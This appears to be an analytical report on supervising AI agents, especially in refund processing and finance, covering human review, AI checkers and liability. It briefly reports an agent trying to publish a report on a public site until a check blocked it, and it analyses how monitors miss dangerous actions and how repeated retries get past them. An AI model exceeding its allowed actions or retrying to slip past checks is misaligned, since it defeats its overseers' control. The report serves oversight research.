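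One option is to have the clerk record her own decision before she sees the agent's. The recommendation then can't influence her first judgement, and the firm gets a record of how often the two disagree. But if deciding for herself takes as long as settling the claim by hand, she gets through 60 claims a day instead of 120. At 120 claims and a 60% catch rate, she catches about 2.2 errors a day, while at 60 claims she would catch only 1.8 even if she missed none.

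This remedy could therefore reduce the number of errors caught in routine refunds. It makes more sense when errors are expensive or the target can't be met another way. This agent's accuracy can reach 99% if reviewers catch 90% of errors, but not if they catch only 60%. The firm would need 124 reviewers working at the slower pace, compared with 167 clerks to settle every claim by hand, so it would lose most of the labour savings from the agent.

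Batch review takes less effort. The agent finishes a logical unit of work before presenting it, so the clerk is interrupted less and can see related decisions side by side. If she looks at twenty claims against the same courier, she may notice that one customer made six of them. But grouping decisions helps only if the reviewer reads them, and the Cigna doctors who reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each denial were also working in batches. Mitchell and colleagues would also leave checks that need no judgement to software, which saves the clerk's attention for the rest. This gives machines a much smaller role than having AI systems do most of the checking.

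Planting known errors is probably the most informative remedy. The firm adds claims with deliberately wrong recommendations to the queue, blocks any payment on them, and counts how many the reviewers catch. Otherwise, it has to guess the catch rate. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the true rate is probably between 50% and 70%, which is precise enough to distinguish a team that needs 47 reviewers from one that needs 70. If clerks start overruling the agent less often, either the agent has improved or the clerks have stopped looking. A fall in the number of planted errors they catch would suggest that the clerks have stopped looking.

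The firm can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of, however, and reviewers may learn to recognise the planted ones. Mitchell and colleagues warn of the second problem, an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to score well on it. They also acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results in performance reviews. They suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining. Ten planted errors per clerk would in any case leave a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way, which is far too wide to rank individuals.

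Mitchell and colleagues recommend keeping reviewers alert and skilled through enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without the machine, which Bainbridge also recommends. If the refund clerks settled claims by hand one day in ten, the firm would need about 52 reviewers instead of 47, which seems a modest expense if the practice works.

The last group of remedies deals with intentions. The reviewer should not gain when the agent's output is approved, and her employer should drop volume targets that discourage scrutiny. At the refund firm, she could report to the risk team instead of a manager whose bonus depends on fast refunds.

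Experiments have to establish whether these measures raise catch rates, and Sterz and colleagues describe the results for several ways of improving oversight as inconsistent. Mitchell and colleagues add that users may dislike designs that make them rely less on AI.

Some critics think measures to make oversight effective are unnecessary because people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that search engine users evaluate a page, whereas agent users must authorise steps in a plan that is still running, and that agents are changing too fast for anyone to get used to them. This reply applies better to a software developer than to a refund clerk, who makes the same kind of decision every day and has a better chance to learn where the agent goes wrong.

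Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they point out that explanations can be wrong or can sway the reader, and that no interface will help a reviewer who is exhausted or unqualified. They also reject the idea that AI systems will soon be aligned well enough with human intentions to need no oversight. That depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and if developers pursue them by training on human ratings, the result will depend on how attentive the raters were.

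### Green's objection

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, doubts that people can provide the oversight such policies require. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, but an agency can avoid the restriction by having a person approve every decision. Others require human discretion or "meaningful" human involvement. The latter work only if people can tell when to overrule an algorithm, and Green concludes that the vast majority of research suggests they can't do so reliably. US judges, for example, have frequently overridden algorithmic recommendations to release defendants, and have often been harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

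Green thinks these policies are harmful as well as ineffective, because promising human oversight makes flawed systems easier to defend. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to use the score if it can't change any sentence, and that if it can, the judge's discretion is unlikely to correct its errors.

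Human oversight also gives leaders someone else to blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy investigative work. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but he holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to deploy such a system. Sterz and colleagues' account is compatible with this view, since it allows a deployer and an overseer to be responsible for the same risk.

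Green wants institutions to justify a system before they use it. For high-stakes decisions, a government agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate, given how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm proved in tests. He would ban some uses, including facial recognition by police. If the agency's plan relies on human oversight, the oversight would be presumed ineffective until the agency showed by experiment that it works, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with the practitioners who will do the job. The plan would then need approval from the public or an elected body, much as new surveillance technology in Cambridge, Massachusetts, needs approval from the city council.

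Green would let an algorithm make most decisions where little discretion is needed and the algorithm is trustworthy. Many routine refunds might meet both conditions. He warns that too much human involvement in such cases could make the decisions worse.

The remedies partly answer Green. He calls it an open empirical question how far better design could improve oversight, and he names recording one's own decision first as a promising technique. The firm could get the evidence he asks for by planting errors in a trial before the agent handles real claims. If the reviewers caught only 20% of the errors, the firm would know not to rely on them. Articles 14 and 26 don't explicitly require such a trial.

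They do less about a problem Green takes from Bainbridge, which is that organisations install these systems because they outperform the people who then have to check them. Suppose the refund agent is right 97% of the time, a clerk working alone is right 95% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. If the clerk records her decision before seeing the agent's, the two will disagree on 7.7% of claims, and the agent will be right in 63% of those disagreements. Always following the clerk would therefore lower accuracy from 97% to 95%. But the disagreements would also include 95% of the agent's errors, so they are a very good guide to which claims need a second look, if the firm has someone able to settle them.

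Better reviewing cannot answer Green's last point, that even perfect oversight would not justify a system that is unjust when it works as intended, and could make that system harder to oppose. Suppose the refund firm tells its agent to refuse claims from certain neighbourhoods because fraud is more common there. A reviewer who checks each refusal against the firm's rules will find nothing wrong. Somebody would have to challenge the rule itself, and a private firm has no equivalent of Green's public vote unless a regulator or its own board fills that role.

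## The case for having AI systems do most of the checking

Better working conditions help reviewers catch errors only in the claims they read. Even if the refund firm's ten reviewers caught every error in the 1,200 claims they read each day, they would catch only 36 of the 300 errors in the day's 10,000 claims. At a million claims a day, they would still catch 36, out of 30,000. Advocates of automated checking conclude that a second AI system should examine every decision, while people write its rules and settle the cases it can't.

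In *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, Tallinn and Ngo argue that AI systems acting on people's behalf will stay trustworthy only if somebody continuously monitors and evaluates what they do. They think this is hard to do, which forces a trade-off between safety and autonomy. A check that takes few resources to run on every action would ease that trade-off, if it works.

### What financial regulators proposed

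The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, calls it impractical for people to monitor agents' decisions in real time as their use grows. But its draft guidance, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), says only that "in some cases" effective monitoring "may require augmentation with another AI agent or other forms of AI". Even where machines do most of the monitoring, the board holds the institution and its staff accountable. The guidance is more cautious than The Asian Banker's article about it, *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, which presents international regulators as moving towards having AI monitor AI.

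The draft includes an arrangement called "AI-in-the-loop", in which AI raises alerts and people respond to them. The board writes that this "may become warranted", but The Asian Banker reports that the board expects it to become warranted as agents multiply. The draft's suggested controls for agents that make payments include human approval above a certain value.

The final guidance, published in October, put more weight on human oversight. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the board now calls more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses, and wants firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must seek approval. The board therefore accepts machine monitoring as an addition to human oversight, but its guidance offers little support for using machines as a replacement.

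### An automated check on a coding agent

The AI developer Anthropic has gone further with Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, Claude Code used to ask permission before it ran a command or changed a file. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives Anthropic's reasons for replacing these requests with an automated check in new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August.

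Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the check works. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead unchecked. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo. One of Anthropic's own models checks most other actions. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, it considers the same material again, reasoning step by step, and either confirms the block or lets the action through. The agent receives the reason for any block and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

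People still set the policy, and can list where the agent may send data, which actions it may not take and any exceptions. In one case inside the company, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The check blocked this and prompted the user for instructions.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic takes this difference as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex (approval fatigue). The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of this on its own, because most commands are safe. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the refund agent's decisions, since that agent is right 97% of the time.

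Many users avoid permission requests altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start with them switched off. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a standing permission, and nearly all of these permissions were broad enough to let the agent run almost any code. Without automated checks, these users' agents would often run unchecked.

The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

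Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the check's performance did not change with session length. Anthropic doesn't report whether the timing of the dangerous command was random, so some of the decline could come from differences between testers who reached 50 requests and those who didn't.

If the refund clerks were as inattentive as these testers, reviewing every claim would raise accuracy only from 97% to 97.4%. But the testers had less reason to be careful than the clerks would, because they were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. They also may not have known what normal commands looked like in those projects. Anthropic also sells the product, and reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use the automated check complete about 25% more pull requests.

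A high catch rate alone doesn't make a check good, because a check that blocked everything would catch 100%. Anthropic doesn't report a false-alarm rate for this experiment, but in an earlier test on 10,000 real commands from its employees, it found that the check blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, which is low enough for everyday use.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

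This comparison is weaker than it looks, even if the model graded every session correctly. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode has 1,000 sessions, six of which involve serious harm, and the safety systems flag all six. If they flag 100 manual sessions and 250 automated ones, the rate of serious harm among flagged sessions is 6% for manual mode and 2.4% for automated mode, even though the automated check prevented nothing.

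Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business depends on. In its earlier account, it concedes that the automated check is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. The study therefore supports automated checking over what typical users do when software keeps interrupting them. Someone who wants to redesign the reviewer's job could accept all of this and point out that users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that people pay more attention to a whole plan than to its hundredth step. But some of those users may have just wanted a different plan.

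### What an 11% miss rate lets through

Suppose an automated check were as good at finding wrong refunds as Anthropic's was at finding dangerous commands. It would examine all 10,000 claims and catch 267 of the 300 errors. With the 0.4% false-alarm rate, it would also hold 39 correct decisions, leaving 306 cases a day for people to settle, which three reviewers could do.

If those reviewers recognised only 60% of the errors sent to them, 140 wrong decisions would remain and accuracy would be 98.6%. That is above the firm's 98% target, which would take 47 reviewers if they read claims at random. The reviewers would probably do better than 60%, because almost nine in ten of their cases would contain an error, compared with three in a hundred under random review. This is the best argument for automated checking, but it uses figures from software, which are unlikely to carry over exactly.

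The firm would also have to decide how strict the check should be. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the fast filter alone missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions that its agents had really attempted and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second look cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. At the refund firm, the filter alone would miss 20 errors a day and need ten reviewers, who would spend most of their time on correct decisions. The full check would miss 51 errors a day and need three reviewers. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

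A small miss rate still means many errors at high volume. If a payments firm's AI system made 30,000 wrong decisions in a million claims a day, a check with an 11% miss rate would let through 3,300 of them. At $50 each, the firm would lose $165,000 a day, compared with $1.5 million without the check. The firm might accept that loss, but the same miss rate would be harder to accept if the errors could destroy something. If a company's agents issued a million commands a day and one in 10,000 was dangerous, 11 of the 100 dangerous commands would get past the check and run each day.

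A blocked agent may try something similar, and each attempt is another chance for the check to fail. If each attempt independently had an 11% chance of passing, the chance that at least one got through would be about 30% after three attempts (1 − 0.89³) and 69% after ten. This is a good reason to bring in a person after a few blocks.

### Two checkers with the same blind spot

A second automated check seems an obvious remedy. If each check misses 11% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both miss only 0.11 × 0.11, or 1.2%. The refund firm would have about four undetected errors a day instead of 33. But if both checks make the same mistakes, the second adds nothing, however good its overall catch rate. What matters is how it performs on the errors that the first one missed:

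| Share of the first check's misses that the second also misses | Errors that pass both each day |
|---|---|
| 11% (unrelated misses) | about 4 |
| 50% | about 17 |
| 100% (identical misses) | 33 |

A clerk who catches 60% of the errors that got past the first check would leave about 13, fewer than an excellent second machine that shares half of the first one's blind spots would. But she would have to read all of the almost 9,700 claims that passed. All ten reviewers together could read only about an eighth of these and would catch two or three errors.

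People and machines can also share blind spots. The check in Anthropic's experiment blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six of the 116 that the check allowed. Both missed the other 110. If their misses had been unrelated, the testers should have refused about 16 of the 116, so six is probably too few to be chance. Some commands presumably looked harmless to everyone. Adding the testers to the check would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, although more attentive people might have raised it further.

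An automated checker can make the same errors as the agent it checks. Both may read the same false information. If a fraudster has altered the courier's tracking page, an agent and a checker that consult it will both conclude that the parcel never arrived. They may also be built on the same model, or on models with similar training, and so misread an unusual contract term in the same way.

Anthropic removes one source of shared error by hiding the agent's explanations and the results of its commands from the model that checks it. In Anthropic's tests, the checking model was worse at spotting agents that exceeded their instructions when it was given this material. Without the material, though, it can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one the agent invented. Hiding the material also doesn't remove whatever the two models learned in common.

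Firms that buy the same checker share its blind spots. Copies of one checker could all pass the same new kind of fraud at once, whereas tired clerks at different firms would probably miss different things at different times. The Financial Stability Board warns that reliance on common models can make institutions behave alike and worsen market stress, but it does not measure the effect.

A firm can measure the overlap in what its two checks miss by planting errors and counting how many get past both. This takes far more planted errors than testing a clerk would. With a hundred, the first check would miss only about 11, too few to judge the second. With a thousand, it would miss about 110, enough to estimate the overlap to within about nine percentage points, and a machine can check that many without fatigue.

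### Who checks the checker

Shankar S, responding to the Financial Stability Board's draft, objected that the draft's list of oversight methods omits the most important criterion, whether oversight is independent of the system it oversees. In one of the board's examples, a person steps in when the AI's output has a low confidence score. But if a refund agent produces its own confidence score, no one will see the claims it gets wrong with high confidence.

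The Financial Stability Board's draft asks institutions to assign monitoring after deployment to staff who did not design or develop the system. Those staff are independent, but the monitoring software they rely on may not be. Anthropic built both Claude Code and the check, and ran the study comparing the check with people. It also had outside firms test the check, but a customer deciding whether to rely on it would want results from someone with no stake in the answer.

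The vendor also controls part of the policy. Anthropic's customers can change what the check trusts and forbids, but the instructions for deciding what a user has authorised are the same for everyone. In most of the misses the company examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised, for instance by taking "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history. Tallinn and Ngo want AI delegates to infer the scope of a task from context, as people do. Both the agent and its checker have to make that inference, so both can get it wrong.

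Auditing becomes harder as the checker improves. With 33 errors left among almost 9,700 passed claims, an auditor would have to read about 880 claims for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, compared with 99 before the firm had a check. Reading 880 would take her more than seven days.

Counting alarms cannot replace an audit, because fewer alarms can mean either that the agent has improved or that the check has become worse. Similarly, when clerks overrule the agent less often, either the agent has improved or the clerks are checking less well. The firm therefore needs to repeat its test with planted errors after every update to the agent or the check. It also needs to sample the agent's decisions before they are corrected, so that corrections do not hide the agent's errors.

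A third AI system could audit the second, but then somebody would have to audit the third, which is Bainbridge's problem of alarms on alarms. People can do the final audit if each stage leaves them less to examine. For example, a small team that can't read a million claims can plant a thousand errors among them and investigate the ones the checks miss.

### Checking the rules instead of the cases

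Some people who accept that nobody can read every change argue that nobody needs to. Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, argues that human reviewers should verify the decisions and contracts a project depends on, and leave software to check each change against them. A contract here is an agreement about what one part of a system must provide to another. There are far fewer decisions and contracts than changes, and they are short and fairly stable, so people can still judge them when agents work faster than anyone can read. Gholinejad marks this claim as opinion.

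A large bank described by The Asian Banker already works roughly this way. Its systems monitor more than 80 million signals a day for fraud, far more than its analysts could ever review. An AI agent proposes detection rules, and the analysts approve every new rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped to write or update three-quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules, and the bank credits the system with helping to cut fraud losses by more than 20% in the first half of its 2026 financial year, compared with a year earlier.

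This only works if the rules stay current. In Gholinejad's model, each change relies on *k* pieces of recorded knowledge, and each piece has a probability *s* of being out of date. The chance that a change relies on at least one outdated piece is

1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If a refund decision relies on five recorded facts, such as the returns period and the list of approved couriers, and each has a 5% chance of being out of date, about 23% of decisions rely on at least one outdated fact. If that chance is 1%, the share falls to about 5%. Not all of these decisions will be wrong, but when one is, a checker that consults the same record will make the same error as the agent and pass it.

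Gholinejad looked for such decay in 452 of the most popular public software projects on GitHub. Nearly half had a file of instructions for coding agents. In the median file that named locations in the project, between 9.5% and 22% of those locations did not exist, depending on how one reads the references. A dead reference may be harmless, so this shows that records decay but not how often the decay causes mistakes. Gholinejad's own system, OSTEON, checks records for decay at the start of every session, but he does not report measuring whether it helps.

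People can also approve a sensible rule without foreseeing its effects. Suppose the refund agent proposes refusing any claim where the courier recorded a signature. A manager might approve this without thinking of the apartment buildings where a neighbour signs for everyone's parcels. She would be more likely to notice this problem if the firm first ran the rule on last month's 300,000 claims. If the rule changed the outcome of 3,000 of them, she could read 100 of those in a day and see whom it would hurt.

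## The case for relying on existing accountability and gradual adoption

The refund firm has reason to test a new rule on last month's claims without being ordered to, because honest customers who are denied refunds will complain, shop elsewhere or sue. Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake under ordinary law. Some people conclude that firms already have enough reason to supervise their AI systems, and that a special limit on delegation would mostly hold up useful work.

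The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a full version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy because people and organisations had to change how they worked. They expect firms to prevent most accidents themselves, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They want safety regulation to address the risks that firms don't.

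Narayanan and Kapoor accept the need for supervision, but they regard human approval of every decision as an extreme form of it that removes most of the benefit of automation. The approver then starts approving decisions without checking them, or a less careful competitor wins. They prefer audits, monitoring, minimal access, reversible actions and automatic shutdowns. People who want to limit delegation could accept all of these and still disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether a firm should decide for itself how much supervision is enough.

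Firms can also adapt the controls they use for employees. An article from the American Association for Physician Leadership recommends giving each agent a role, a defined scope of authority, rules for referring cases upwards, supervision and an audit trail. For example, a firm that doesn't let new clerks approve $5,000 refunds can set the same limit for its agent. But if a clerk settles 60 refund claims a day and an agent settles 10,000, a careless agent can make many more mistakes before anyone notices.

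### Slow adoption where mistakes are costly

Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as assessing criminal risk. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. The researchers think safety is a major reason, because complex models are hard to test for every situation. A tool from the health software company Epic predicted sepsis well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

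Supporters of gradual adoption expect organisations to trust an AI system with important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. The sepsis tool doesn't fit this expectation well, because hospitals were using it before its weakness was known.

Banks and insurers seem cautious. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes three meetings with regulated firms in late 2025. The firms supported the existing rules, and most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. They said their risk teams' caution may delay new systems, partly because staff with AI expertise are scarce and partly because the teams want to be able to prove compliance. They disagreed about whether this much caution was ideal.

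Firms talking to their regulator have an interest in sounding careful and in praising flexible rules. But several also admitted that their usual way of validating a model, which emphasises understanding how it turns inputs into outputs, would not be sustainable as agents spread, and this supports the case for a limit. They wanted more testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes instead. So their caution may be slowing adoption now without giving them a validation method that will work later.

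The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* calls the Bank's regulation flexible and promises action when justified. Parliament's Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank rejected this accusation, pointing to its simulations and scenario analysis.

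Critics of the normal-technology view, including the AI Futures Project in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, dispute that adoption is slow in high-stakes work. The EU has also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which weakens one of the restraints Narayanan and Kapoor relied on. In May 2026 they accepted in their newsletter that there was mounting evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. This doesn't contradict their view, which is about how fast organisations adopt AI, but it means slow adoption has to provide more of the protection.

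### What too much supervision costs

Suppose each of the refund firm's reviewers costs $240 a day and each wrong refund costs the firm $50. The 47 reviewers who check claims at random cost $11,280 a day and catch about 100 errors. That is roughly $113 per error, more than twice what the firm saves by catching it. The 12 reviewers who check only suspicious claims catch the same number for about $29 per error, so they are worth employing. A firm that pays for its own mistakes would work this out without a regulator.

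If the firm holds claims until a reviewer approves them, supervision also makes customers wait longer. Random review would delay about 5,400 correct decisions a day to fix 100 wrong ones.

Keeping work from an agent also has a downside. If clerks are right 95% of the time and the agent 97%, a firm that keeps all its claims with clerks for a year while it recruits reviewers makes about 73,000 more mistakes than the agent would have made alone. Those mistakes are easy to overlook because they look like ordinary business.

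Rules can also discourage good supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against laws that treat a decision as either fully automated or not, because a firm then gets no credit for careful monitoring and audit.

In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a restriction needs more justification if it anticipates harm that hasn't happened, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They mainly criticize restrictions on which AI models companies may release. By their criteria, a limit on delegation is a fairly modest intervention. It would be precautionary, but it would fall on the firm whose agent causes the harm, and a legislature could pass it in the normal way. A review of their work in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, also finds that their argument does not extend to laws against the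 present harms of AI.

### More autonomy and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, examines how much authority people actually give agents. It draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. New Claude Code users let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions behind them, this rose to over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

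Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she stops approving actions, interrupting is her main way to correct the agent.

This exchange could explain the whole increase, but only if interruption rates differ greatly between the two kinds of session. If all sessions had the same number of turns and experience changed only how often people turn approval off, the rates would have to be about 1% of turns with approval on and 21% with it off. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

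Supervision may have declined as well. An interruption shows that the user was paying some attention, but not that she caught an error. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users corrected the agent or supplied missing technical context in 32% of cases. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If those proportions hold for experienced users, they correct or inform the agent in only about 3% of turns. They may not have lost much by giving up approval of commands, though, since testers in Anthropic's later experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous ones.

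Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Between October 2025 and January 2026, the agent's longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth, without the jumps that new models would be expected to cause. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

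Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that one of Anthropic's models succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The company concedes that this isn't directly comparable with its own figures, because METR measures how long the task would take a person and Anthropic measures how long the agent runs.

This overhang can exist even when people have delegated too much. Anthropic compares the authority people grant with what the model can do, while supporters of a limit compare it with what people can supervise. The refund agent might be able to settle much larger claims, but its ten reviewers would still be too few for the claims it settles now.

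The study's figures on risk are more reassuring. Only 0.8% of actions by customers' agents appeared irreversible, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. But Anthropic's model made these judgements, and it often overestimated human involvement. People appeared to be involved in 67% of actions on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can test the result before they use it. In law, medicine or finance, checking the work may take as much expertise as doing it.

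Anthropic advises governments to consider whether people can monitor agents and intervene, rather than require human approval of every action. It sells agents that such a requirement would slow down, but its advice is consistent with the evidence that people approve repeated requests by reflex.

### When someone else bears the loss

Kulveit and colleagues expect careful firms to lose out to careless ones. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that this has often happened, for example in meatpacking, mining and the steamboat industry. They think it happened because firms could make others bear the consequences of poor safety, and that it stopped once regulation made the firms bear them.

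Whether the 12 targeted reviewers help the refund firm compete depends on who pays for errors. A competitor without them saves $2,880 a day but lets through 100 more errors. If each error costs the competitor $50, it loses $5,000 and the careful firm has the advantage. But suppose the errors are wrongly refused claims, and only one customer in five gets her $50 back. The competitor then pays $1,000 and comes out $1,880 ahead, while its customers lose $4,000.

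Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of careful firms winning is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and leads the industry, while Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these outcomes, though four companies are too few to prove it, and the fourth, Tesla, is an unresolved case. It also helps that people can usually trace a crash to the car. They contrast this with social media, where harm is much harder to trace to a product and neither markets nor regulators did enough. A customer who is refused a refund knows she lost it, but she can't easily tell whether the agent is refusing thousands of others for the same bad reason.

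Firms can also try to pass responsibility to their customers. Adoni (2026), in *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*, reports that the broker Robinhood considers customers "solely responsible" for what their trading agents do. He thinks regulators are unlikely to put all the blame on traders.

Better Markets' *When the machine decides liability* objects that liability law assumes a responsible human. For example, negligence depends on whether someone acted unreasonably, and intent on what they were thinking. A claimant may struggle to prove either when a model made the decision. This is less of a problem where the law holds the company responsible, as the tribunal did with Air Canada. But the passenger in that case knew what the chatbot had told him and could show that it was wrong.

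### Making firms pay in advance

Liability also applies after harm has occurred. PYMNTS describes a proposal to stop agents from exceeding set boundaries while they operate, much as automated controls on aircraft block unsafe actions by pilots. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend similar controls and accept that liability has limits, including uncertainty about what caused a harm. A firm that expects to pay for harm may install such controls voluntarily, unless the possible harm exceeds what it could pay.

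Mandatory insurance can give firms more reason to limit the harm their AI agents could cause. Suppose a payments firm has $1 million in assets, and its agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $5 million in harm. The expected harm is $50,000 a year. Without insurance, the firm can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $10,000 and it has too little reason to be careful. If the law required full cover, an insurer would charge at least $50,000 a year. If a hard limit in the payment software reduced the worst case to $500,000, the expected harm would fall to $5,000, and the firm would get a lower premium for installing the limit before anything went wrong.

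Insurers need a record of past losses to set such prices. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that car insurers have one, but that nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes. Insurers would soon have enough data on everyday refund errors, but not on failures that hit every firm using the same model on the same day, which would also bring all the claims at once. Fortune (2026) describes a related proposal for a standard protocol for locking up funds, filing claims and reimbursing people when agents fail.

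A penalty that the company pays may not matter much to the manager who chose to delegate. In UK banking, regulators can fine or ban a senior manager if the firm breaks the rules in an area she runs and she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. This gives her a reason to ask how many claims each reviewer reads before she expands the agent's work, but also to collect signatures that protect her, whether or not anyone reads the claims. Personal liability will improve supervision only if regulators judge her steps by results, such as the share of planted errors that her reviewers catch.

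### Authority that grows by small steps

Gradual adoption is safest when somebody decides each step. Suppose the refund firm lets its agent pay up to $50 without approval, and a team leader raises the limit by 20% after every quarter without trouble. After three years the limit is about $446. No single increase was large enough to go to the board, and nobody asked whether the agent should have about nine times its original limit.

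Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that the agent's good performance justified each increase. But a good record on $50 refunds is weaker evidence about $446 refunds, which give fraudsters more reason to study how the agent decides. The firm may also still have the same ten reviewers. If an insurer asked for the current limit at each annual renewal, or a senior manager had to sign for it, someone would have to compare it with the original limit.

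## Whether delegation has outrun supervision in finance

Finance has better records of AI use than most industries because regulators survey firms about it. The 2026 surveys suggest that firms check AI systems more thoroughly before launch than afterwards, and that few firms understand in depth the systems they buy. They also suggest that few financial firms let agents make payments, trade or settle customers' cases alone. Delegation has therefore already outrun supervision in some ways, but the gap that could do the most damage, with poorly supervised agents taking these actions alone, is still a risk.

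### What UK firms say they have delegated

The main evidence is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey published on 26 October by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator for finance. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 responding firms use AI, compared with 75% in 2024, though the mix of firms and the questions changed between the two surveys. Most detailed findings come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey. Of these, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy.

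Two percent of 105 is about two firms. Even if the regulators had drawn the 105 at random, that result would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 0.5% to 7%. Legal 500 cautions that the results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector. The 80% is also uncertain because it covers only 105 of the 196 respondents. If none of the other 91 had agents, the share among all 196 would be 43%, and it can't be higher than 86%, the share that use AI at all.

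The previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), also reported 2% for full autonomy, but as a share of AI uses rather than firms, so it doesn't help establish a trend.

The number of firms is also a poor measure of how many decisions they have delegated. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that the top ten respondents accounted for 43% of the AI systems in the survey and 62% of those with high materiality, meaning the ones that matter most to the business. If one of the two firms with broadly autonomous agents is a large bank, its agents may make more decisions than the agents of dozens of smaller firms.

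The 2% figure also measures only formal authority. A firm whose clerks approve an agent's recommendations without reading the cases can still truthfully report that people make the decisions, and the survey can't show how often this happens.

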